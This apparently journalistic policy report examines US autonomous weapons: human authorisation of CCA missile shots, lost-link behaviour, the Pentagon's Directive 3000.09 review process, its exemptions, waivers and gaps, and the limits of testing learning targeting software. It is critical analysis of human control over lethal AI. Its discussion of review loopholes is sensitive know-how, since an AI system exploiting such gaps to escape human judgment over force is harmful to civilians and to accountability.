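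This arrangement could improve human control, because the Air Force can replace software that identifies targets poorly or confuses pilots with a competitor's and keep its jets. The arrangement also makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to what a CCA will do. Anduril's Lattice software handled the target data in the July missile test. If the Air Force chooses Collins or Shield AI instead, the same aircraft may search differently, rank contacts differently and show the operator different information. A-GRA can ensure that the new software's commands reach the aircraft, but it can't ensure that those commands are good.

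### One engagement, step by step

A pilot can give a CCA a task, such as guarding the airspace to the north, by selecting it on a cockpit display. A data link then sends the task to the CCA. In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot used such a display to send an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, on a combat air patrol. The pilot also moved its waypoints and gave it simulated threats to engage.

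The CCA's mission software plans a route and a search pattern, and the flying software follows them. When a sensor detects an aircraft, the mission software combines successive readings into a track, which is an estimate of the aircraft's position, speed and direction. The track may also include data from the fighter or another aircraft. The software must then determine whether the detected aircraft is hostile, or give a person enough information to decide.

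The CCA moves into position and a person authorises the missile launch. In July, Lattice received the target data, a human operator authorised the shot, and the aircraft completed the launch. An AIM-120 generally flies towards the target's expected position and switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight, so the operator has little chance to correct a mistake after launch.

Under the Pentagon's directive, an engagement is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target. The Air Force also describes its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) as semi-autonomous. As with other targeting software, the operator's approval may add little human control if the software has already found, identified and recommended the target.

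### Who authorises the missile

The Air Force says "a human operator" authorises the release of weapons. Primary Ignition reports that only that person holds this authority at all times. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* also reports that the aircraft is not authorised to use weapons independently.

These statements do not specify whether the operator is the fighter pilot, someone on the ground or a crew member on another aircraft. The pilot is closest to the fight and probably has the shortest link to the CCA, but is also flying a jet and watching for threats. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres per second, would close a 60-kilometre gap in 100 seconds. An operator on the ground could give the target full attention, but would depend on a longer link that may be easier for an enemy to disrupt.

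The Air Force's wording also describes what the aircraft is permitted to do, not what it can technically do. Once software can track a target and complete a launch after one approval, removing the approval step may be a fairly small technical change, but it would be a large legal and policy change and the weapon would generally need senior review.

### If the link fails

If the link fails before anyone authorises a shot, the CCA must not fire under the Air Force's rule. Its flying software can still keep it in the air, so it could go home, fly to an agreed meeting point or continue searching without using its weapons. The Air Force did not say which of these it would do in its statements on the July test.

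The harder case is a link that fails just after authorisation. Suppose the operator approves an attack on one aircraft, but the CCA needs another 20 seconds to get into position. If it fires after losing contact, it is still attacking the target a person chose. But in those 20 seconds the target may turn away or cross paths with a friendly aircraft, and the operator can no longer call off the attack. A rule that approval expires when the link drops would prevent this, but the CCA would lose some shots.

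Frequent jamming would leave the Air Force with the same choice the Navy has with its drone ships, although a CCA that isn't allowed to fire is still useful as a decoy or sensor. Because the CCA's flying software is separate from its mission software, the Air Force can also let a jet that has lost contact fly home by itself without letting it choose targets.

### Evidence from simulated and real dogfights

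The best-known tests of autonomous air combat predate the CCA's first flight. In August 2020 the research agency DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights, in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. But the simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot provide. The program also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to make in training.

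DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. They flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but did not publish who won.

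The tests are good evidence that software can fly a fighter, but much weaker evidence that it should decide whom to attack. The software manoeuvred hard near another aircraft without breaking safety limits. However, the X-62A fired no weapons and faced only one opponent, known in advance to be the "enemy". A CCA with AIM-120s would usually fight at longer range, where identifying a contact can be harder than outmanoeuvring it.

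Less evidence has been published on how well a fighter pilot can direct a CCA. In a late-2025 test, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 with a tablet. A General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The February test therefore used a dedicated pilot interface and ran government autonomy software on the F-22.

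Each test used only one drone, and the public accounts, which come largely from the manufacturer, include no measurements of the pilot's workload or errors. The tests show that the controls work, but not that a pilot in combat could check targets for two CCAs at once, which the 2023 plan assumed. In 2025, the House Armed Services Committee told the Air Force to brief it on the controls for CCA operators.

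### The experimental unit and its bases

The Air Force has given its prototypes to an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the unit is working out how to use them in combat. In April 2026 the unit's own personnel flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes this as a departure from relying on engineers and test pilots.

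In July the unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for an exercise lasting several days. The CCAs flew with crewed aircraft and took part in simulated combat. The exercise also tested the Air Force's plan to spread aircraft across many small bases, so that a few enemy missiles cannot destroy them all on the ground.

Starting early lets operators find confusing displays or impractical procedures before the Air Force has hundreds of jets. But the unit's main job is to develop tactics, and its exercises cannot replace independent testing. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee was concerned that the unit might duplicate other tests and asked for a report on whether it did.

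The Air Force prefers Beale Air Force Base in California as the home for its first unit of rapidly deployable CCAs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how the Air Force will store, transport and maintain hundreds of large drones. Keeping them on the ground in peacetime saves money only if they work when they come out of storage. Dispersing them in wartime would mean sending mechanics, fuel and missiles to many more places.

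### Schedule risk and the Navy's carrier drone

The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 104 costly Pentagon programmes but did not assess the CCA individually. It found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that 18 of 40 programmes that entered a faster buying route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. The CCA has moved much faster than the average so far, going from prototype to production contracts in about two years. Its mission software is the least settled part, and the Air Force will not choose a main software supplier until a year after ordering the aircraft.

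The Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft, shows how long a large uncrewed aircraft can take to develop even without a combat role. The Navy planned its first developmental flight for 2021, but it took place in April 2026, according to Legis1, a site that summarises government reports. The Navy approved initial production a month later and expects the drone to enter service in 2029, four years later than first planned. It blames the delay on production problems and a labour strike, among other causes. The Pentagon puts the cost at $255.8 million per aircraft. The Navy has also begun work on combat drones similar to the CCA. Like the MQ-25, they would have to withstand carrier landings and salt air, but they would also carry weapons.

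## The autonomous weapons directive and its senior review

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs the weapons on all of these ships, quadcopters and jets, and it sets much stricter requirements when software chooses the targets. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the original version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks signed the current one in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it added no major new limits. They thought its main achievement was to turn a vague review process into a procedure that officials could follow.

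The Pentagon announced in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that the core of the policy had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Some of the smaller changes still matter a good deal for the new fleets because they concern uncrewed ships and drones that lose contact with their operators.

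### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is worded the same in both versions. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) writes that changing the phrase would have been very significant because American diplomats have made it a centrepiece of their position at the United Nations. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive and now works at the think tank CNAS.

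The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. It adds that this judgment requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. An officer might therefore meet the standard by sending a drone over a stretch of desert that holds only enemy armour, even though nobody picks the tank it hits an hour later. Whether that was appropriate would depend largely on how sure the officer could be that the area held nothing else.

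There is a reasonable case for leaving the required level of human judgment open. If a person had to approve every shot, it would be very hard to defend a ship against 20 missiles arriving together, but a rule loose enough for that ship would be far too loose for an infantry drone in a town. The drawback is that the requirement does not rule out any particular weapon, so an outsider can seldom show that the Pentagon has broken it.

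Other requirements in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. The limit on area is new. Scharre takes the requirement to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space.

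Weapons must also undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The controls must show the operator the state of the system and which actions the person and the machine each perform, and must come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Since 2023 the directive has required that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. Scharre notes that this is often a problem with deep neural networks.

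The new version is softer in one respect. In 2012 testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas now they must "provide sufficient confidence". A new definition describes minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This is more honest, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but the directive does not specify the acceptable level. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which, if they exist, would be the closest thing to a number in the policy.

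### What officials have said about the loop

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop", but Pentagon officials gave reporters a different impression in 2026. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a person "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. A June Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes an official saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

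The statement to NOTUS is wrong about the directive. It is also hard to reconcile with the supervised defensive weapons that the directive exempts from senior review, because those weapons are meant to fire without waiting for approval. The statement to Bloomberg is harder to refute, since "critical operational decisions" could mean deciding to switch a weapon on.

Either official may have been describing current practice fairly accurately. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the Pentagon does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no report to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon. Practice can change, however, without a change to the directive. According to NDTV, in targeting guidance revised in April, the Pentagon anticipates that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".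 The directive, unlike a press statement, would bind a programme manager who built such a system.

### The rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits the sentence that set this requirement. Scharre does not include the omission among the significant changes he discusses.

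A designer still can't use the omission to avoid senior review of a drone that hunts for targets when jammed. Such a drone has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with any autonomous mode no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption. In 2012, a drone that broke the rule on lost communications would also have needed senior review.

The 2023 text changed what designers have to demonstrate. The 2012 rule was about what the machine did after its link failed, while the current exemption depends on how people *intend* the weapon to function. Jamming and poor communications now appear only in a long list of possible causes of failure, which designers must minimise. Suppose a drone's tracking software drifts from the marked truck to a nearby bus after the radio cuts out. Under the 2012 rule, the designers would have had to answer for a specific behaviour that the Pentagon had told them to prevent.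 Under the 2023 text, the same event is a failure, and a certain rate of failure is acceptable. The old wording gave better protection for quadcopters that will often lose contact near their targets.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when it issued the 2023 version, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies cover cyber systems. The directive's examples of hand-guided munitions are laser-guided and wire-guided ones. An Army attack drone that a soldier steers through a fibre-optic cable until it explodes may therefore be outside the directive, unless its software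 takes over part of the attack.

For everything else, the 2023 version has a flowchart. In slightly simplified form, it asks:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or is the weapon meant to work only in a semi-autonomous way?
2. Is it a supervised weapon that attacks objects, and does it defend a crewed platform or a staffed installation against attacks that are too fast or too numerous?
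3. Is it a supervised weapon that attacks objects in order to defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary buying process without senior review. Otherwise, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

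An earlier approval no longer covers a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use, have changed substantially. Scharre considers this addition especially important. It will be awkward to apply to small drones because Hegseth's July 2025 memo called for retraining AI models every night. One night's retraining would rarely count as a substantial change, but a few months of it might, and the directive does not specify how to add up small changes.

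The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is also new. The 2012 directive let supervised defensive weapons skip senior review only if they protected crewed platforms or staffed installations, where somebody was close enough to shut down a malfunctioning gun by hand. The 2023 version no longer requires anyone to be nearby. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. He also notes that the exemption for weapons defending people covers only fast or massed attacks, a limit that doesn't apply to weapons defending uncrewed machines.

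Much depends on who decides whether a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the directive does not name that official or require anyone independent to check the decision. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on this point soon after the directive came out. The under secretary for acquisition must, however, ensure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and once before fielding. Before 2023, according to Scharre, the buying process did not require programmes even to consider whether they needed review.

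### What the officials must verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
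|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the way commanders plan to use the weapon. | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it. |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the intended limits, break off or ask the operator. | Not a separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take it into account. | Not a separate item |
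| Failures and tampering | The design addresses them. | Safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor the weapon in service. |
| Testing | Plans are in place. | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly. |
| Training and controls | Not a separate item | Operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand. |
| AI principles | Plans are in place to follow them. | Use of the AI will be consistent with them. |
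| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

The two items that most directly concern hitting the wrong target, the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets, appear only in the column for formal development. This matters because the Pentagon increasingly buys finished products. The directive requires both approvals when the department plans to develop a weapon and then field it. If a company develops an armed drone with its own money, as the Navy's marketplace and the Drone Dominance Program encourage, the Pentagon could argue that only the fielding review applies. The weapon would still have to comply with the general rule on time and area, and the fielding tests ought to reveal many targeting errors, but nobody would have had to certify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets.

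"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, so it does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A unit such as the Air Force's experimental group in Nevada can therefore try out an autonomous function before the fielding review. This is sensible up to a point, because the reviewers need evidence. But by the time they see a weapon, the Pentagon may already have trained people to use it and budgeted for it.

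### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which Scharre calls an escape clause. In 2012 the officials responsible for the review had to request a waiver together. Since 2023 the research under secretary, the acquisition under secretary or either of the other two approvers can request one alone. Two people can therefore set aside a review that otherwise needs three signatures at each stage.

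The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. But a law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

The 2012 version barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review, but the current waiver clause does not. The services must still arrange legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because another part of the directive requires them and the waiver does not extend to that part. However, a weapon granted a waiver could reach troops without senior officials having confirmed that its legal review was complete.

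### The working group's limits

The 2023 version of the directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which helps the senior officials prepare their decisions. The policy office chairs it. The other members come from the offices for acquisition, research, legal affairs, AI and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyers. The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats of their own. Members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so contractors cannot join.

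When a service asks, the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. It can't approve or refuse anything. The directive gives it no power to examine a weapon whose developers have not asked for advice, to inspect the paperwork for an exemption or to publish its conclusions. The directive also gives it no budget, since the members' own offices pay their expenses. This arrangement should work well for developers who are confused about the rules, but it offers little protection against those who prefer not to ask.

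Each review covers a type of weapon, so 10,000 identical drones need only one, but a wide variety of designs could overwhelm the reviewers. The Drone Dominance Program replaces its designs quickly, and each design may receive frequent software updates. If even a few of those designs acquired an autonomous mode each year, three very senior officials would have to study weapons that might be obsolete before they approved them.

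### Five weapons in the flowchart

A destroyer's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches is an autonomous weapon, because it picks its targets. It needs no senior review because it is supervised, attacks objects and defends a crewed ship against fast attacks. The directive's word for these objects is "materiel", which Scharre illustrates with aircraft and vehicles as well as missiles. Aircraft and vehicles often have people in them, so the exempt gun can kill people even though it is not allowed to select them as targets.

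A similar gun could be mounted on an uncrewed ship to protect it from attacking drones, with an operator ashore who can stop it. This weapon would have needed senior review in 2012 but is now exempt. It is unclear whether it still counts as supervised when the enemy jams the operator's link. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an attack in time "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and poor communications as causes of failure. On a strict reading, the gun should cease fire when it loses contact, or people should have some other way to stop it. On a looser reading, it is enough that the designers provided a stop button that works most of the time. Because the weapon is exempt, no senior official has to decide which reading is right.

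A drone ship that searches an area for enemy warships and attacks those it finds is a much easier case, because it chooses its own targets and is not defending anything. It needs approval at both stages if the Pentagon develops it. The same ship could be exempt from review if an operator on another ship selected each target, or selected one particular flotilla. If the Navy later gave it software to find targets by itself, the update would need senior review even though the ship and its missiles looked the same.

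The question for the Army is how the directive treats a drone that loses its radio link just after its operator has marked a tank. If the drone goes on to hit that tank, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The 2012 rule on lost communications would also have allowed this, since a person had already selected the target. If the designers let the drone attack another tank when it can't find the marked one, it has an autonomous mode and needs review. A drone that switches tanks by mistake falls between these cases. It does not need senior review for that reason, but its testers should find out how often it happens.

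The hardest of the five scenarios is a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. When the operator launches the swarm, the formation is a "specific target group", so the attack is semi-autonomous. In the scenario, 20 minutes have passed since anyone last saw the tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in that time, so the formation could be spread over a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks may also be in that area, perhaps including some whose crews are trying to surrender.

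If a surveillance drone has followed each tank the whole time, the swarm can still attack the group that the operator chose. Without that tracking, the swarm can only look for vehicles that resemble tanks, and the directive specifically rules out treating a type of tank as a group. The swarm would then be operating as an autonomous weapon, which a commander may not use without senior approval. The safest design would apply the rule on time and area by requiring the operator to choose again, and would call off the attack if jamming prevented an answer. Just Security, which devised the scenario, says that searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It adds that if the swarm then violated the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

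### Whether anyone has used the review

There is little evidence about the review's use. In 2019, nearly seven years after Carter signed the directive, the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have undergone senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked about this finding at a Pentagon briefing on 30 January 2023, the official there said he could not comment on individual weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress may know more, since a December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to it every year on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

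One explanation is that the review deters bad proposals. A programme manager who would have to persuade three senior officials twice may decide that an autonomous mode isn't worth the trouble. Just Security's example of Anduril's Altius drones fits this explanation, since their software can do more than the company says operators allow. But Just Security also attributes such restraint partly to technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected behaviour in new surroundings. Officers who don't trust the software have good reason to keep a person in charge even without the directive.

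A better-supported explanation for the absence of known reviews is that the exemptions cover most of what the Pentagon had bought by 2019. Guided missiles that attack a target chosen by a person are exempt. So are defensive systems such as Aegis and the Army's Patriot when supervised crews use them against incoming aircraft and missiles. Confusion probably contributed too. Scharre recalls that the 2012 version did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask. If so, one or two weapons that should have been reviewed might not have been.

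Secrecy could also explain the record, because the 2019 finding covered only *known* reviews. The Pentagon has good reasons not to describe what an unfinished weapon can do, but they don't apply to totals. It could publish the number of requests, refusals, exemptions and waivers each year without naming any weapon, and those figures would do much to settle which explanation is right. If they showed many exemptions and no requests, for example, it would be much more likely that the review has very little to do than that it works as a deterrent.

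The exemptions and the confusion are probably enough to explain the years up to 2019. They explain 2026 less well, when the procedure is clearer and the Pentagon is buying AI-enabled attack drones for battlefields full of jamming. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one programme that could eventually need senior review. Under the flowchart, it would need that review if its weapons attacked ships or shore targets by themselves.

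### Trump's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a broad order on AI in defence and intelligence. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and requires a review of it every year. By contrast, the 2012 version lasted more than ten years, and its only amendment, in 2017, was administrative.

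In brief instructions in the White House memorandum, Trump ordered that the rewritten directive ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that it follow the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and the nearest substitute is "controllability", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed".

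That is a different standard from the directive's. A supervised weapon would meet it if its operator could stop an attack in progress. Arguably, a weapon would also meet it if engineers fixed its software after it had hit the wrong building. Little will be lost if the new directive keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds controllability. But if controllability replaces that standard, the Pentagon will have moved from requiring human judgment before force is used towards correcting errors afterwards.

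Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC is more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), but that title is premature for autonomous weapons. Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, but he did not abolish the senior review or change who must sign. Whether the review remains and who must sign depend on the rewritten directive.

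Three months after the deadline, no new text had become public. Vincent's list of milestones for AutoWarCom does not include the directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting guidance. By law it must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers could learn of one before the public does. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same September deadline, and that annex could contain parts of the new policy on autonomous weapons.

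### Proposals for the rewrite

Just Security argues for better definitions rather than a new system. It recommends that the Pentagon use hard cases, such as the scattering tanks, to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. It also recommends that the directive cover "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out a series of steps instead of only sorting information. In a network of such programs, one might find a vehicle, another recommend attacking it and a third assign a drone. Each drone could qualify as semi-autonomous even though the important choices took place elsewhere in the network.

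The change to target groups would take little effort and would help people in the field, because a lieutenant with a swarm needs to know in advance when permission ends. Covering networks would be harder, because the senior review considers one weapon at a time, and there may be no obvious moment when a constantly changing network enters formal development or fielding. Restoring the 2012 sentence on lost communications would be simpler and would place a clear duty on the designers of the machines that the Pentagon is buying in bulk.

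Human Rights Watch puts more weight on openness, including disclosure of whether the Pentagon has reviewed any weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made a narrower request in the summer of 2026, when he wrote to Hegseth asking what considerations were guiding the update. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS. He fears that removing people from decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. His point supports yearly reviews, but it also suggests that each review will face pressure to reduce restrictions.

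Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the directive so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that hit their targets, but they may be less interested in a slow review when an unreliable drone costs $5,000 and the enemy already has thousands of them. Horowitz would still like Congress to put the central role of people in decisions about force into law, where a new directive could not remove it. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels either.

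## Testing, safety and legal review before a weapon is fielded

Few weapons need senior review, but the Pentagon normally puts a weapon through operational testing, a safety review and a legal review before troops use it. Each is meant to catch different faults, since a lawful quadcopter can still explode in a soldier's hands, and one that is safe to handle may be useless under enemy jamming.

### Operational testing

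Developers first test whether a weapon meets its specifications. Later, in operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, describes the aim of operational testing as finding out whether the weapon would be useful in combat. Each service has its own test organisation, which runs the trials and records hits, breakdowns and operators' complaints.

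The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who works for the defense secretary, checks that those trials are tough enough. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to an August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director must approve a major programme's test plan before operational testing starts, and afterwards reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

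The Pentagon cannot move a major weapon into full-rate production until the testing director submits a report, but the secretary may still decide to buy the weapon if the report is bad. The director's main powers are to delay a programme by rejecting a weak test plan and to give Congress reasons to cut its funding.

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the office must by law oversee programmes above a certain cost and any others that the secretary designates as major, and that the director may add more. A cost threshold suits a warship better than a $5,000 drone whose design may last a year. The Gauntlets for Army drones put military operators at the controls, as an operational test would, but the people running them are trying to buy drones quickly, and a company's ranking depends partly on its factory.

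### Weapon safety boards

The services' weapon safety boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, deal mainly with dangers to the people who carry, store and launch a weapon. For example, a warhead might go off when someone drops the drone, a battery might catch fire in a ship's magazine, or a nearby radar might trigger a fuze.

Developers give a board their analysis of the hazards, the results of drop, heat and radio-interference tests, and the design of the fuze and of any software that arms it. The board's specialists rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then recommend changes or conditions, such as a minimum distance the drone must fly before its warhead arms. An official must formally accept any remaining risk, and a greater risk generally requires a more senior official. A board can keep a weapon off a ship for months, but someone senior enough can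 usually accept the risk and go ahead.

Safety boards examine whether software could arm or fire a weapon by accident. They mostly don't consider whether a drone might attack the wrong truck 10 kilometres away, so a safety certificate is poor evidence that the drone recognises its targets.

### Legal review

Military or civilian lawyers review each new weapon under the law of war. They read a description of the weapon, its effects on the human body, its intended use and its test results. They first check whether a treaty or other rule specifically bans the weapon. They also ask whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that troops cannot direct it at a particular military target.

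Legal review produces a written opinion, sometimes with limits on how troops may use the weapon. Pentagon policy bars a service from fielding a weapon that its lawyers find unlawful, so legal review is formally the strongest of the three checks. But weapons rarely fail outright, because the lawyers judge each weapon's normal intended use. A rifle, for example, passes even though someone could shoot a civilian with it.

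Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon rely unusually heavily on test results. To judge whether a drone that hunts for trucks is indiscriminate, they need to know how often its software mistakes a bus for a truck, and in what surroundings. Without a measured error rate, they can review only what the designers intended the drone to do.

### Why learning software is hard to test

Engineers can test an ordinary fuze across its expected range of temperatures and impacts and be fairly confident that it will work in between. Testing cannot give the same confidence in software that has learned to recognise vehicles from examples. If ten conditions affect a drone's camera, including light, dust, viewing angle and camouflage, and each has five settings, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. Testers cannot try them all, and they may overlook a condition that matters, such as a burnt-out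 lorry that looks intact from above, while the enemy will be searching for whatever they missed.

Swarms are also harder to test because the drones react to one another. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950, and a false detection by one can spread to the rest. Some faults may appear only when several drones lose contact at once, and testing each drone separately would miss them. A flight by 100 drones counts as only one trial of the swarm.

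### What 300 clean trials can show

If a drone attacks the wrong object with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 trials without a mistake, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

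In an order of 30,000 drones, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 300 attacks on the wrong object. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a mistake, which would use up the order. If 300 trials produced one mistake instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

This is still affordable for cheap drones. Destroying 300 of them at $5,000 each costs $1.5 million, or 1 per cent of the price of the first 30,000. The second Gauntlet's 1,858 sorties covered 23 designs, or about 81 sorties each. Even if one of those designs had never failed, its true failure rate could have been nearly 4 per cent. By contrast, the YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's uncrewed jets, fired a single live missile in July. The 3/*n* shortcut does not work for a single trial, but under the full formula that shot is compatible with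 a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. The Air Force also had simulations, though their value depends on how closely they match a real launch.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble combat. Three hundred flights over the same stretch of desert in the same week share most of their conditions, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. They also give little information about how the weapon would perform in a wet town in winter.

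### What an update does to the evidence

After a software update, earlier trials count only if testers can show that the change does not affect what those trials measured. This is easy for a patch to the battery display but much harder for a retrained neural network, because retraining adjusts many of the network's internal values together. It may improve recognition of tanks under trees but worsen recognition of tanks in snow. Unless testers can rule that out, they must restart the count from zero, because the 300 clean trials tested software that the drone no longer runs.

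If software is retrained every night, as Hegseth wants, flying 300 new trials after each update would take 109,500 flights a year for a single design. A sensible alternative is to replay recorded video through the new software, which can check thousands of cases overnight, and save real flights for cases where its outputs have changed. Replay works well for testing recognition but less well for testing the steps that follow, because recorded video does not change when the drone turns, and the drones in the recording cannot react to the one being tested.

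All of this needs people who know how to design such tests and read the results.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the DOT&E office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential work there that slowed the deployment of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

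Published figures for Hegseth's cut to the Pentagon's testing office differ because they start from different counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he reduced the office's civilian posts to 30 from 126 authorised, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people before the order, including military staff, and 46 afterwards. The cut was therefore about three-quarters of the authorised civilian posts, or about half of the people in the Military Times count.

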